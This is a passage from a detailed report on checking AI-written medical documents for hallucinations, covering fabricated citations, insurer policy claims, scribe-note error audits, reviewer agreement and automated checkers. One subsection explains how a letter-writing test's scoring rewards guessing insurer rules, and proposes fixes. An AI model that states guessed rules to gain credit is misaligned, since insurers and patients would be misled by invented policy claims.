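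Most of the difficulty lies in citations classed as unresolved. Zhao and colleagues used four models, all now old, to generate 17,443 citations, and in nearly every test between 36% and 61% were unresolved. They then checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 unresolved ones. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and 15 remained unresolved. Since the unresolved class mixes fabricated and real citations, an auditor can't accept or reject it as a whole and has to look up each citation, starting with the authors.

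Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searches three databases and has no category for unresolved citations, so every citation below the cutoff for a probable match counts as hallucinated. A language model with web search checked a sample of 75 citations labelled hallucinated and found that eight were real, though that count may not be exact. In another sample, 71 of 75 "probable" matches were real, yet Naser's main results apparently count probable matches as hallucinated too. The hallucination rates in those results range from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. Naser calls these rates conservative, but both errors raise them.

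Checking a reference's author names exposes a fake better than checking its title. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their checker on 100 references known to be fabricated. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". Among the 28 partial cases, the titles averaged 94 out of 100 for similarity to a real paper, and the author names averaged 8.

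Their formula still gives the title 60% of the weight and the authors 25%. If a reference lists no authors, the program uses the title score in place of the author score. A letter that gives only a title and a journal therefore omits the most useful clue, the authors, and the checker becomes more likely to accept it. The test also contained no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 out of 100, and the test cannot show how often the checker flags a real reference by mistake.

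### Comparing the checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests reference checkers on a mix of real and faulty references. The benchmark has 2,526 entries and covers 14 kinds of error, from placeholder authors to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The table shows some of the results. The last column applies them to a set of references in which 2% are faulty, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a scientific conference.

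| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
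| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The last column is low throughout because real references far outnumber faulty ones. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 158 others. If 29% were faulty, as with ChatGPT-4o in the DENIED-AI pilot, about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be right. It could therefore save an auditor a good deal of time on letters from an older model, though its false flags would be a nuisance for a conference.

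Surprisingly, database searches did not reduce GPT-5.1's false alarms. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases. A checker should flag a reference only when all the suitable databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and send other doubtful cases to a person.

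Recent papers cause more false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar work as fake. Letters to insurers often rely on recent trials, so a model working from memory is a poor choice for checking their citations.

The two best rows need some caution because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound. Most of the benchmark's entries come from machine-learning conferences rather than medical journals. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

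The ranking depends on what counts as a hallucination. If a real paper cited with a wrong detail does not count, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage version. An auditor can avoid the dispute by recording altered citations separately from invented ones. Changing the definition does not help with INNO2VATE, because the benchmark tests only whether a reference is correct, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

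### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references himself. A journal editor still found one that did not exist. He told the Chinese journalist 林 that this led him to measure how often such references get published (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*).

*Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*, a letter by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues in *The Lancet* (May 2026), examines how often papers cite works that do not exist. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 did so in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise coincides with the spread of language models, but Topaz accepts that the audit does not establish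 the cause.

HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describes how a team collected 125.6 million references from open-access papers and checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, as ThePrint reports, or about one in 24,000 of those checked. The true number is probably higher, because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, and the 23% of references that the team excluded may well contain more fakes than the ones they checked. Topaz puts the checker's accuracy at 91%.

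Review articles matter most to an auditor because guidelines and insurers' policies draw on them. In the interview, Topaz gives 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews, against 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. These figures fit the audit's totals only if they are counts of affected papers instead of references, but either way the rate is about 57% higher for reviews. In the most extreme case, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

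*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit also covering about 2.5 million papers, examined 111 million references from three preprint collections and a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases have always made some references impossible to match, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into use. For PubMed Central, the rise had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or about one in 370.

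The *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026 is roughly one in 7,000 checkable references, assuming papers had their usual number of references. Differences in method explain at least some of the large gap between the two audits' rates. Topaz's team looked for individual fakes among references with identifiers. The other audit included references without identifiers and estimated a total, so it doesn't identify which of the extra unmatched references are fake. The *Lancet* figure is probably too low. The other estimate could be too high if ordinary errors have also become more common, though the researchers consider it a lower bound.

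Peer review removes few of these references. When the same researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references through to publication, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Corrections are also rare. Of the papers that Topaz's team flagged, 98.4% had not been corrected or retracted.

Google Scholar includes entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. The audit of 111 million references accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake title cited in a few papers can pass that test. An auditor should find the work itself, or at least its abstract on PubMed or the publisher's site, before marking a citation as real.

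## Checking statements about insurer policies

Letters to insurers often include a sentence about the insurer's rules, such as "your plan covers this drug after two others have failed". These sentences are usually the hardest to check. The patient's record seldom contains the rule, and no index covers insurers' policies the way PubMed covers papers. The rules differ between insurers and between plans from the same insurer. They also change, and some are not public.

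*Final Prior Authorization Rules Look to Streamline the Process, but Issues Remain* (2024), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, describes a study of more than 200 private plans that run Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The plans differed widely, even within a single state, on whether they required prior authorization for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction.

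Coverage rules can also depend on the patient's employer. Under step therapy, a plan pays for a drug only after the patient has tried another one. Some states require commercial plans to allow exceptions, but these laws do not apply to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. According to KFF, self-insured plans cover most people with insurance through work. Two patients with the same insurer can therefore face different rules for the same drug. Employers also change their rules. *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their self-insured plans.

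A model that relies on memory may state an outdated rule. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that training data may not reflect recent changes to coverage policies. Their warning is about tools used in insurance decisions, but it applies equally to a model that drafts letters for a clinic. They also found that some staff who prepare coverage requests at Stanford Health Care knew very little about how generative AI works, so a clinic can't assume its staff will notice an outdated rule.

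### Rules that the models had to supply themselves

Awan and Raza hid the field containing the insurer's most likely reason to refuse, because a clinic's software normally has the patient's data but not the insurer's criteria. The models therefore had to recall or guess the insurer's rule to earn the two points for addressing it. In one case, the rule was that UnitedHealthcare approves a biologic drug only after two conventional arthritis drugs have failed.

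The table shows the results. The figures for all 45 letters and for the 29 other letters follow from the published averages and counts.

| Model | Average score (out of 2) | Full marks, all 45 letters | Full marks, 16 step therapy letters | Full marks, 29 other letters | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 372 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.89 | 40 | 14 | 26 | 466 words |
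| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.98 | 44 | 15 | 29 | 610 words |

GPT-4o lost nearly all its points on step therapy rules. Awan and Raza write that it missed these rules at twice the rate of the other two models, but their counts show a larger gap, with eight misses for GPT-4o, two for Gemini and one for Claude. All three models are now old, so the ranking matters less than how the test worked.

All three models fell short in only one case. The patient had osteoarthritis in both knees and a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public Medicare insurance for older people, and the request was for injections of hyaluronic acid, a gel meant to lubricate the joint. According to the hidden field, such plans require that steroid injections and physical therapy have failed first. Every letter included the relevant treatment history, but none explicitly connected it to the insurer's requirement,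 so none received full marks. An auditor checking for hallucinations would not flag this, because the letters gave the facts and left out a rule that the models had not been given.

Awan and Raza also list four scenarios, including this one, in which they say no model got a perfect total score. The list can't be right, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect total in 44 of the 45 scenarios, which leaves at most one. They suggest that models do worse when insurers' criteria are new, vary between payers or leave a lot to the insurer's discretion. This is plausible, and their advice to send such requests to a clinician for extra review is still sensible.

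### How the scoring rewards guessing

The scoring criterion gives points for addressing the right rule and, as described, takes none away for stating a wrong one. Suppose a letter earns one point for listing the patient's earlier treatments and a second point for naming the insurer's rule correctly. If the model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

```
without a guess: 1
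with a guess:    2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p
```

Guessing raises the expected score even when the model is probably wrong. A letter could also state several rules and earn full marks because one matched. The longest letters scored highest and the shortest scored lowest. Extra guesses could explain this, but the longer letters also contained more evidence, so the pattern doesn't show that the models were guessing.

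If a wrong rule lost *k* points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only if *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, were greater than *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). With a penalty of three points, *p* would have to be above 75%. However, someone would have to look up every rule in every letter to apply the penalty.

A simpler fix is to score each letter separately on whether it includes the facts an insurer is likely to look for and on the accuracy of any insurer rules it cites. The knee letters would do well on the first score, because a sentence like "steroid injections and physical therapy did not give lasting relief" is useful to the insurer's reviewer whatever the exact rule is.

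The hidden field can also be wrong for a particular patient. The knee scenario attributes one requirement to Medicare Advantage plans in general, but Awan and Raza describe insurers' criteria for these injections as discretionary and inconsistently published. A letter could therefore state one plan's rule correctly and still not match the field.

These scores do not measure how often the models invented a rule, because a letter can get full marks with a false rule alongside the correct one, or lose a point without stating any false rules. Mello and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance. To measure how often models invent policy rules, researchers would have to extract every rule stated in a set of letters and compare each one with the policy that applied to that patient.

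### Finding the policy and comparing it

The auditor can check a stated rule in six steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims: which plan has the rule, which treatment it covers, what must have happened first, and for how long.
2. Identify the patient's exact plan, including the state, the year and whether an employer funds it. The clinic may have to ask the insurer.
3. Find the insurer's own policy document. Drugs given in a clinic usually come under a medical policy, and drugs from a pharmacy under the plan's drug list. For Medicare, search the Medicare Coverage Database, which holds national decisions and those of regional contractors. For a Medicare Advantage plan, check both the database and the plan's own policy.
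4. Confirm that the document covers the same treatment for the same condition and was in force on the date of the letter.
5. Compare each requirement, including numbers, exceptions and whether the policy joins its conditions with "and" or "or".
6. Record one of the labels below with the document's title, its effective date and the relevant passage. Save a copy, because the insurer may replace the page.

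| Label | When it applies | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The policy in force for this plan contains the requirement | Correct |
| Outdated | An earlier version contained it, but the version in force does not | Hallucination (a real rule at the wrong time) |
| For another plan | The requirement belongs to a different plan, insurer or treatment | Hallucination (a real rule in the wrong place) |
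| Not found | The auditor can't find the requirement anywhere | Depends on whether the auditor has read the right policy |

A requirement marked "not found" counts as a hallucination if the auditor has read the policy in force. If the insurer does not publish the policy, the claim remains unresolved until the insurer answers the clinic. The clinic can also delete the sentence, which is often the best solution because an insurer does not need a letter to explain its own rules.

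For an appeal, the auditor should start with the refusal, which may name the requirement the insurer thinks the patient has not met. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools that draft appeals from the patient's medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines. If the model received the plan document, the auditor can compare the appeal with it, but should still confirm that the document was current.

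### A worked example with a federal deadline

The US rule CMS-0057-F sets time limits for some prior authorization decisions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, issued it in January 2024. It is a useful example because its text is public and the time limit that applies, if any, depends on the plan, the treatment and the date.

Suppose a letter dated 2 March 2026 requests a knee replacement and ends with "Your plan must decide this standard request within seven calendar days." CMS (2024) gives that limit for non-urgent requests, generally from 1 January 2026, and a 72-hour limit for urgent ones. The table shows how the label changes with the details of the case.

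| Patient's plan | Request | Limit in the letter | What the auditor finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Knee replacement | 7 days | This limit applies from 1 January 2026 | Current |
| Medicare Advantage | Knee replacement | 14 days | This was the limit before 2026 | Outdated |
| Plan from the federal insurance marketplace | Knee replacement | 7 days | The rule covers these plans but exempts them from its time limits. Their limit is generally 15 days | For another plan |
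| Large employer's plan | Knee replacement | 7 days | The rule does not cover the plan | For another plan, unless the plan's own terms or another law set the same limit |
| Medicare Advantage | Adalimumab | 7 days | The rule does not cover drugs, which have their own time limits | For another plan (here, another treatment) |

The marketplace plan is the easiest to get wrong, because the rule lists these plans among the covered insurers and exempts them from the seven-day limit in only a few bracketed words. A newer proposed rule (CMS, 2026) would extend the limit to these plans from October 2027. An auditor could also mistake this proposal for a rule in force and approve the sentence more than a year too early.

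A step therapy rule needs the same checks of plan, treatment and date. The auditor also has to check how many drugs the patient must try and for how long, which drugs count, and whether the policy accepts side effects as a reason for stopping.

### Whether the patient meets the criteria

Letters often combine a claim about the policy with a claim about the patient. The two claims need to be checked against different sources, as these sentences about the earlier adalimumab case show.

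| Sentence in the letter | Patient's record needed? | Policy needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your plan requires two conventional drugs to have failed" | No | Yes |
| "Methotrexate and hydroxychloroquine did not control the disease" | Yes | No |
| "The patient meets your criteria for adalimumab" | Yes | Yes |

The third sentence can be false even if the first two are true. The policy might also require a tuberculosis test, or count a drug only if the patient took it at a minimum dose. The auditor has to list every condition in the policy and find evidence for each in the record. If the record has no tuberculosis test, the sentence is unsupported, even though the patient may well have had one.

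The auditor should grade the statement about the plan's rule separately from the statement about the patient's treatment history. For example, a letter might wrongly state that the plan requires three failed drugs and add a failed course of sulfasalazine that the patient never took. Correcting only the rule would leave the invented treatment in the patient's history. An auditor who finds a wrong step therapy rule should therefore closely check the treatments listed to satisfy it.

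### What the federal rule makes machine-readable

CMS-0057-F could make some of this checking easier. It applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and marketplace plans sold through the federal exchange. Since 1 January 2026, these insurers have generally had to give a specific reason when they refuse a prior authorization request, and they had to publish their first prior authorization figures by 31 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, most of them must also run a Prior Authorization API, which lets a clinic's software query the insurer's system.

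At the end of August 2026, CMS's page about the rule still gave both January dates. In November, CMS and the federal office for health IT announced events where insurers and clinics could test their software before the deadline (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization*). TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) describes a survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry body, in which only one in ten payers was completely ready and 17% had not started.

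The API will have to give a clinic's software information on whether a service needs prior authorization and what documentation the insurer requires. An auditor also needs the coverage criteria. "Send the physical therapy notes" is a documentation requirement, while "six weeks of physical therapy must have failed" is a coverage criterion. KFF points out that the rule does not address the clinical criteria plans use to make decisions. An insurer could therefore meet the January deadline and still keep its criteria in an ordinary document, or not publish them at all.

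Two technical guides for the API, Coverage Requirements Discovery and Documentation Templates and Rules, may narrow this gap by setting out standard ways to exchange an insurer's requirements. If an electronic form asks how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had, an auditor at least learns that the number matters, though not necessarily what the minimum is. The 2024 rule only recommends these guides. WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* reports that the government adopted newer versions of them from 1 October 2026, and CMS has proposed making insurers use them from October 2027. Digitizing prior authorization policies may be slow work. Payers told WEDI in an early 2025 survey that it was one of their three biggest challenges.

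The 2024 rule also excludes drugs, the subject of many of the letters discussed here. CMS explains that drug requests follow different standards and deadlines, although insurers may choose to include drugs covered under a plan's medical benefit. The 2026 proposal would extend electronic prior authorization to drugs from October 2027, and it includes a request for comments on how to streamline step therapy. Most employer plans are also outside the 2024 rule. An auditor checking a January 2027 letter about adalimumab or esketamine will usually still have to find and read the insurer's policy.

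## How the reviewer and the instructions change the count

Two auditors comparing the same note with the same transcript can count very different numbers of errors, because each has to decide how serious or how certain a mistake must be before it counts. Fox and colleagues measured this effect on their census of scribe notes by changing only the reviewer's instruction.

### One list of suspected errors, two instructions

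The researchers sampled 115 of the 565 notes, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. The model Claude Opus 5 had reviewed all of these suspected errors under a strict instruction during the census. It then reviewed them again with the same notes and transcripts but a lenient instruction.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a suspected error if the note was at all defensible or if the model was unsure. It also had to excuse paraphrases, standard abbreviations, documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

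| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

"Strict" here means strict about accepting a claim that the note contains an error, so a strict reviewer finds fewer errors. Some other papers use the word for a reviewer who is strict with the note and so finds more.

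Claude changed its verdict on 902 suspected errors, always from rejecting to upholding. The choice of model mattered less than the instruction, but GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict wording. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreak to Claude's verdicts raised the share of suspected errors upheld by one percentage point, which could be chance.

The instruction also affected how the three scribes compared. Under the strict review, the share of suspected errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient review, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks.

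The two instructions define an error differently and no answer key exists for these notes, so neither 9.3% nor 79.0% is the true rate. The strict instruction excludes real mistakes judged unimportant, while the lenient one counts matters of documentation style as errors. Both figures are also percentages of the suspected errors flagged by an earlier search, so neither review could find an error that the search had missed. Both would probably have been higher if the search had flagged fewer doubtful cases.

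The clinicians who checked samples from the census seem closer to the lenient standard, since they overturned every rejection they saw. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items put to them, and the researchers planted no false accusations among them. The clinicians may simply have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, so they have a business interest in concluding that buyers should look closely at how a vendor evaluates its product. They have published the instructions and the models' verdicts, but not the scribes' notes.

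### Which errors survive a strict review

In the full census, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing models upheld depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Suspected error | Number reviewed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
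| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| History written up as examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Wrong doses come first because a reviewer can judge them from the text alone. To confirm an omission, the reviewer also has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

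Errors can be serious even when the rate is low. In two groups of confirmed errors in the census, the document recorded a plan or an option as a completed action, and 44 of the 46 findings in those groups received the most serious clinical grade.

To see why the reviewers accepted so few omissions, the researchers had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected ones. It judged 17 of the missing facts immaterial and nine unnecessary in that kind of note. It found that another ten appeared elsewhere in the note and one had never been in the transcript. It judged the remaining three to be real omissions that the reviewers had wrongly rejected. A physician on the research team then looked at ten of the 40, including those three, and abstained on two but did not consider any of the ten a reportable omission. For most of the ten, the physician saw only part of the note, so this check could not reliably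 show whether the missing facts were recorded elsewhere.

The instruction therefore changes the mix of errors as well as the total. In the sample of 1,295, the strict review upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient review 88.5%. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in several earlier audits by human reviewers. Those audits also covered different products, but if the models had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class in the census.

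Besides listing the required facts beforehand, an auditor should therefore decide whether a fact in the wrong section counts as present.

### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Standards differ most over claims that nobody stated but a clinician might infer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* includes a consultation with a man who has burning stomach pain after meals, takes ibuprofen nearly every day and has a father who had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the model's note lists peptic ulcer disease.

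On the literal view, this diagnosis is an error because nobody in the room said it. The best argument for that view is that a later reader will take the diagnosis for the doctor's own conclusion. Fox and colleagues describe a similar distinction made by Australia's medicines regulator, which applies its medical device rules to a scribe that generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not to one that only transcribes the conversation.

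A plausible inference can also be wrong. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary in which a model wrote that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The patient did have septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues defend the opposing view that a clinical note is supposed to interpret the conversation. If evaluators penalize every conclusion that wasn't stated in the conversation, developers may train their models to leave out reasoning that other clinicians need.

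Vachhani and colleagues tested two automated judges on notes from 100 consultations. The first marked a claim as a hallucination if the transcript did not directly state it, and the average rate was 35.2%. The second also accepted reasonable inferences, and the average fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

The fall of 26 points overstates the effect of accepting inferences, because the researchers also changed several other things. The second judge treated brand and generic drug names as equivalent, compared each claim with facts from every section of the note, and could look up terms in SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and drug databases. The first judge had flagged "emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he called it Zestril. Someone who rejects all inferences could still accept both. The paper does not report how much of the fall came from inferences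 alone. The judge's average also matched the human annotators' average, but this does not show that they flagged the same claims.

Some of the claims the second judge accepted are questionable. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a suggestion, which the doctor never made, to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist. The note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year). The transcript doesn't include his age or how much he smoked, only that he smoked for about 15 years.

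A lower hallucination rate also suits the researchers' employer, the documentation vendor Augnito, which is a reason to examine the accepted claims closely.

The two sides are closer than you would expect from their figures. Even the strict instruction in the scribe census allowed justified inferences, and Ye and colleagues grade a diabetes diagnosis inferred from long-term metformin as weakly supported. It is harder to decide how far an inference may go. A workable rule is to allow inferences about the patient's condition but require direct evidence for anything somebody did, found or decided. Under this rule, peptic ulcer disease is a reasonable inference for the doctor to confirm, because the doctor's own tests and treatment point to it. The referral and the finding of "no acute distress" are unsupported, even if they are routine.

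### How far clinicians agree with one another

Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading. If two people each approve 95% of claims, they will agree on most of them even if they never read the source. Statisticians therefore use coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance:

```
coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

Cohen's kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, which avoids very low values when nearly every item gets the same label.

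The choice of coefficient can greatly change the measured agreement between reviewers. In the scribe census, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 86.2% of the 5,898 suspected errors. Both rejected most of them, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.44. AC1 for the same verdicts is about 0.82. A kappa from one audit therefore cannot be compared with an AC1 from another.

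In the DENIED-AI pilot on appeal letters, McCarthy and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of −0.18 for the radiologists' content scores and −0.085 for grammar. Four radiologists read each of the 12 letters, according to the Radiology Business article *Large language models offer potential for helping appeal denied radiology claims*. The small number of letters and the scoring scale may both have contributed to the low agreement. The content scores averaged 3.9 out of 5, and Fleiss' kappa in its usual form treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. The content score also combined accuracy, personalization and references, so the −0.18 doesn't directly measure disagreement over hallucinations.

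Reviewers can grade appeal letters more consistently than this. In Kiser and colleagues' study of radiotherapy appeals, three radiation oncologists reached Cohen's kappas of 0.41 to 0.91, depending on what they scored.

Bergman and colleagues (2026), whose results Fox and colleagues cite, tested this more directly. Ten clinicians judged whether already flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement (AC1) was only 0.24. In another study by Bergman's group, all of whom were affiliated with the vendor under evaluation, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

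In the largest set of human judgements here, from Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing 13,290 statements from hospital summaries with the patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each statement. They agreed 88.5% of the time on short claims taken from model-written summaries, but only 34.0% of the time (AC1 0.09) on the claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported".

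Part of that drop is built into the calculation, because selecting those claims excludes every claim that all three clinicians accepted. But the 34.0% also suggests that all three seldom called the same claim unsupported. If the figure is an average over pairs, as it appears to be, it is close to the 33% that results when two clinicians agree and the third does not, since only one of the three pairs then agrees. An audit should therefore report agreement on the disputed claims separately, because a high overall figure may show only that reviewers recognise correct claims.

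### How model-based checkers work

A model-based checker usually works in three steps:

1. **Split:** it breaks the document into sentences or short claims.
2. **Retrieve:** for each claim, it searches the patient's record for the most relevant passages.
3. **Judge:** a language model compares the claim with those passages and labels it.

VeriFact, the checker built by Chung and colleagues, uses an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, to rewrite both the summary and the patient's notes as short statements. For each summary statement, it searches the record by meaning and by shared words, then ranks the results. The judge receives the best matches, with their dates and note types, and labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

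Splitting the text well matters because a checker cannot verify a fragment. When the researchers divided doctors' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of them were incomplete, vague or otherwise impossible to call true or false, compared with 0.4% of the short claims produced when a model rewrote the text.

VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' final labels in up to 92.7% of cases, or 93.2% in a later version of the study, according to Fox and colleagues. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, since the clinicians' highest agreement with one another was 88.5%. This comparison favours the software, because VeriFact was compared with labels settled by majority vote and adjudication, while the clinicians were compared with other individual clinicians, who also make mistakes. If each clinician labelled 94% of claims correctly and their mistakes were independent,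 two of them would agree only about 89% of the time, yet each would match the correct label more often than VeriFact does.

The checker's labels can also overlap. In one example, VeriFact marked a history of cardiomyopathy as "not supported" because the retrieved passages did not mention it, and marked vomiting as "not addressed" for the same reason. An auditor who counts only "not supported" claims as hallucinations would count the cardiomyopathy claim but not the vomiting claim.

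CuraView, built by Ye and colleagues, checks whole sentences. It first organizes the patient's record as a graph that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs, test results and other facts. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 closest items in the graph and the items directly connected to them. This can help when a claim depends on facts from different tables, such as a prescription and an allergy.

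The researchers tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients, after a model had planted errors in some of them. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, caught 43.0% of the contradictions before any training for the task. After training on similar planted errors, it caught 90.9%, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were right. When the test also included unsupported claims, it caught 83.5% of the errors, and 81.2% of its flags were right.

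CuraView was much worse at naming the kind of error, with an F1 score of only 0.111 for invented facts. This is a concern because invented facts were the most common error it reported in real model output. When the researchers ran it on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and labelled 38 of those as invented facts. No physician checked the flags, so 29% is not a reliable hallucination rate for Meditron-7B.

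A checker of this type can compare a claim only with the passages it retrieves. In one case, CuraView flagged a correct sentence about intravenous fluids because the treatment was not in the procedure records, although the discharge instructions implied it. A person therefore still has to search the rest of the record.

### Choosing between rules, models and people

Zeba and colleagues' entirely rule-based checker missed 31% of unsupported statements, and clinicians often disagree about doubtful statements, so it makes sense to divide the checking according to what each claim requires.

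| Task | Best suited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a code exists, converting units, recalculating scores | Fixed rules | There is one right answer, and the program gives the same result every time |
| Splitting text into claims, finding passages in a long record, recognising paraphrases | A model | The wording varies too much for fixed rules, and a person can check samples |
| Detecting denials and changes of status | A model, with a person to confirm | The words match the source, but their meaning depends on context |
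| Looking for omissions | A person to set the list of required facts, then a model to look for each one | Models find missing facts more reliably when they have a list |
| Judging inferences, severity and whether a trial supports a claim | A person | The answer depends on clinical judgement, and someone has to take responsibility for it |

Having a program convert the units before a model judges a dose can prevent false alarms. A human reviewer should also see the evidence behind each flag, because they can't check a flag from a score alone.

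### Testing a checker with planted errors

An auditor can plant errors of every kind, not just swapped drug names, and count how many a checker catches. This avoids much of the disagreement between reviewers, because the auditor knows what changed. The steps are:

1. Collect documents from the software under audit, and have a person check and correct them.
2. Make copies with one error each. Record the original text, the change, its category and its place in the document.
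3. Keep the errors plausible. Ye and colleagues ruled out values such as a blood pressure of 500/300, which any reader would notice.
4. Spread the errors through the document. In the scribe census, the reviewing models were somewhat more likely to uphold errors near the start of a note, although the mix of error types may explain this.
5. Mix the altered copies with unaltered ones and run the checker without marking which is which.
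6. Count an error as caught only if the checker identifies the planted change. A flag on a different sentence does not count.
7. Report the results separately for each kind of error, along with the false alarms on the unaltered documents.

For a corrected version of the invented esketamine letter, the set could include these changes:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace escitalopram with citalopram | Whether the checker still matches substrings |
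| Change the PHQ-9 score from 21 to 12 | Comparison of values |
| Change "requesting esketamine" to "taking esketamine" | Changes of status |
| Add that the patient's mother had depression | Invented facts |
| Delete venlafaxine from the treatment history but leave it in the closing paragraph | Omissions that a repeated mention can hide |
| Replace escitalopram with Lexapro, its brand name | False alarms, since the letter is still correct |

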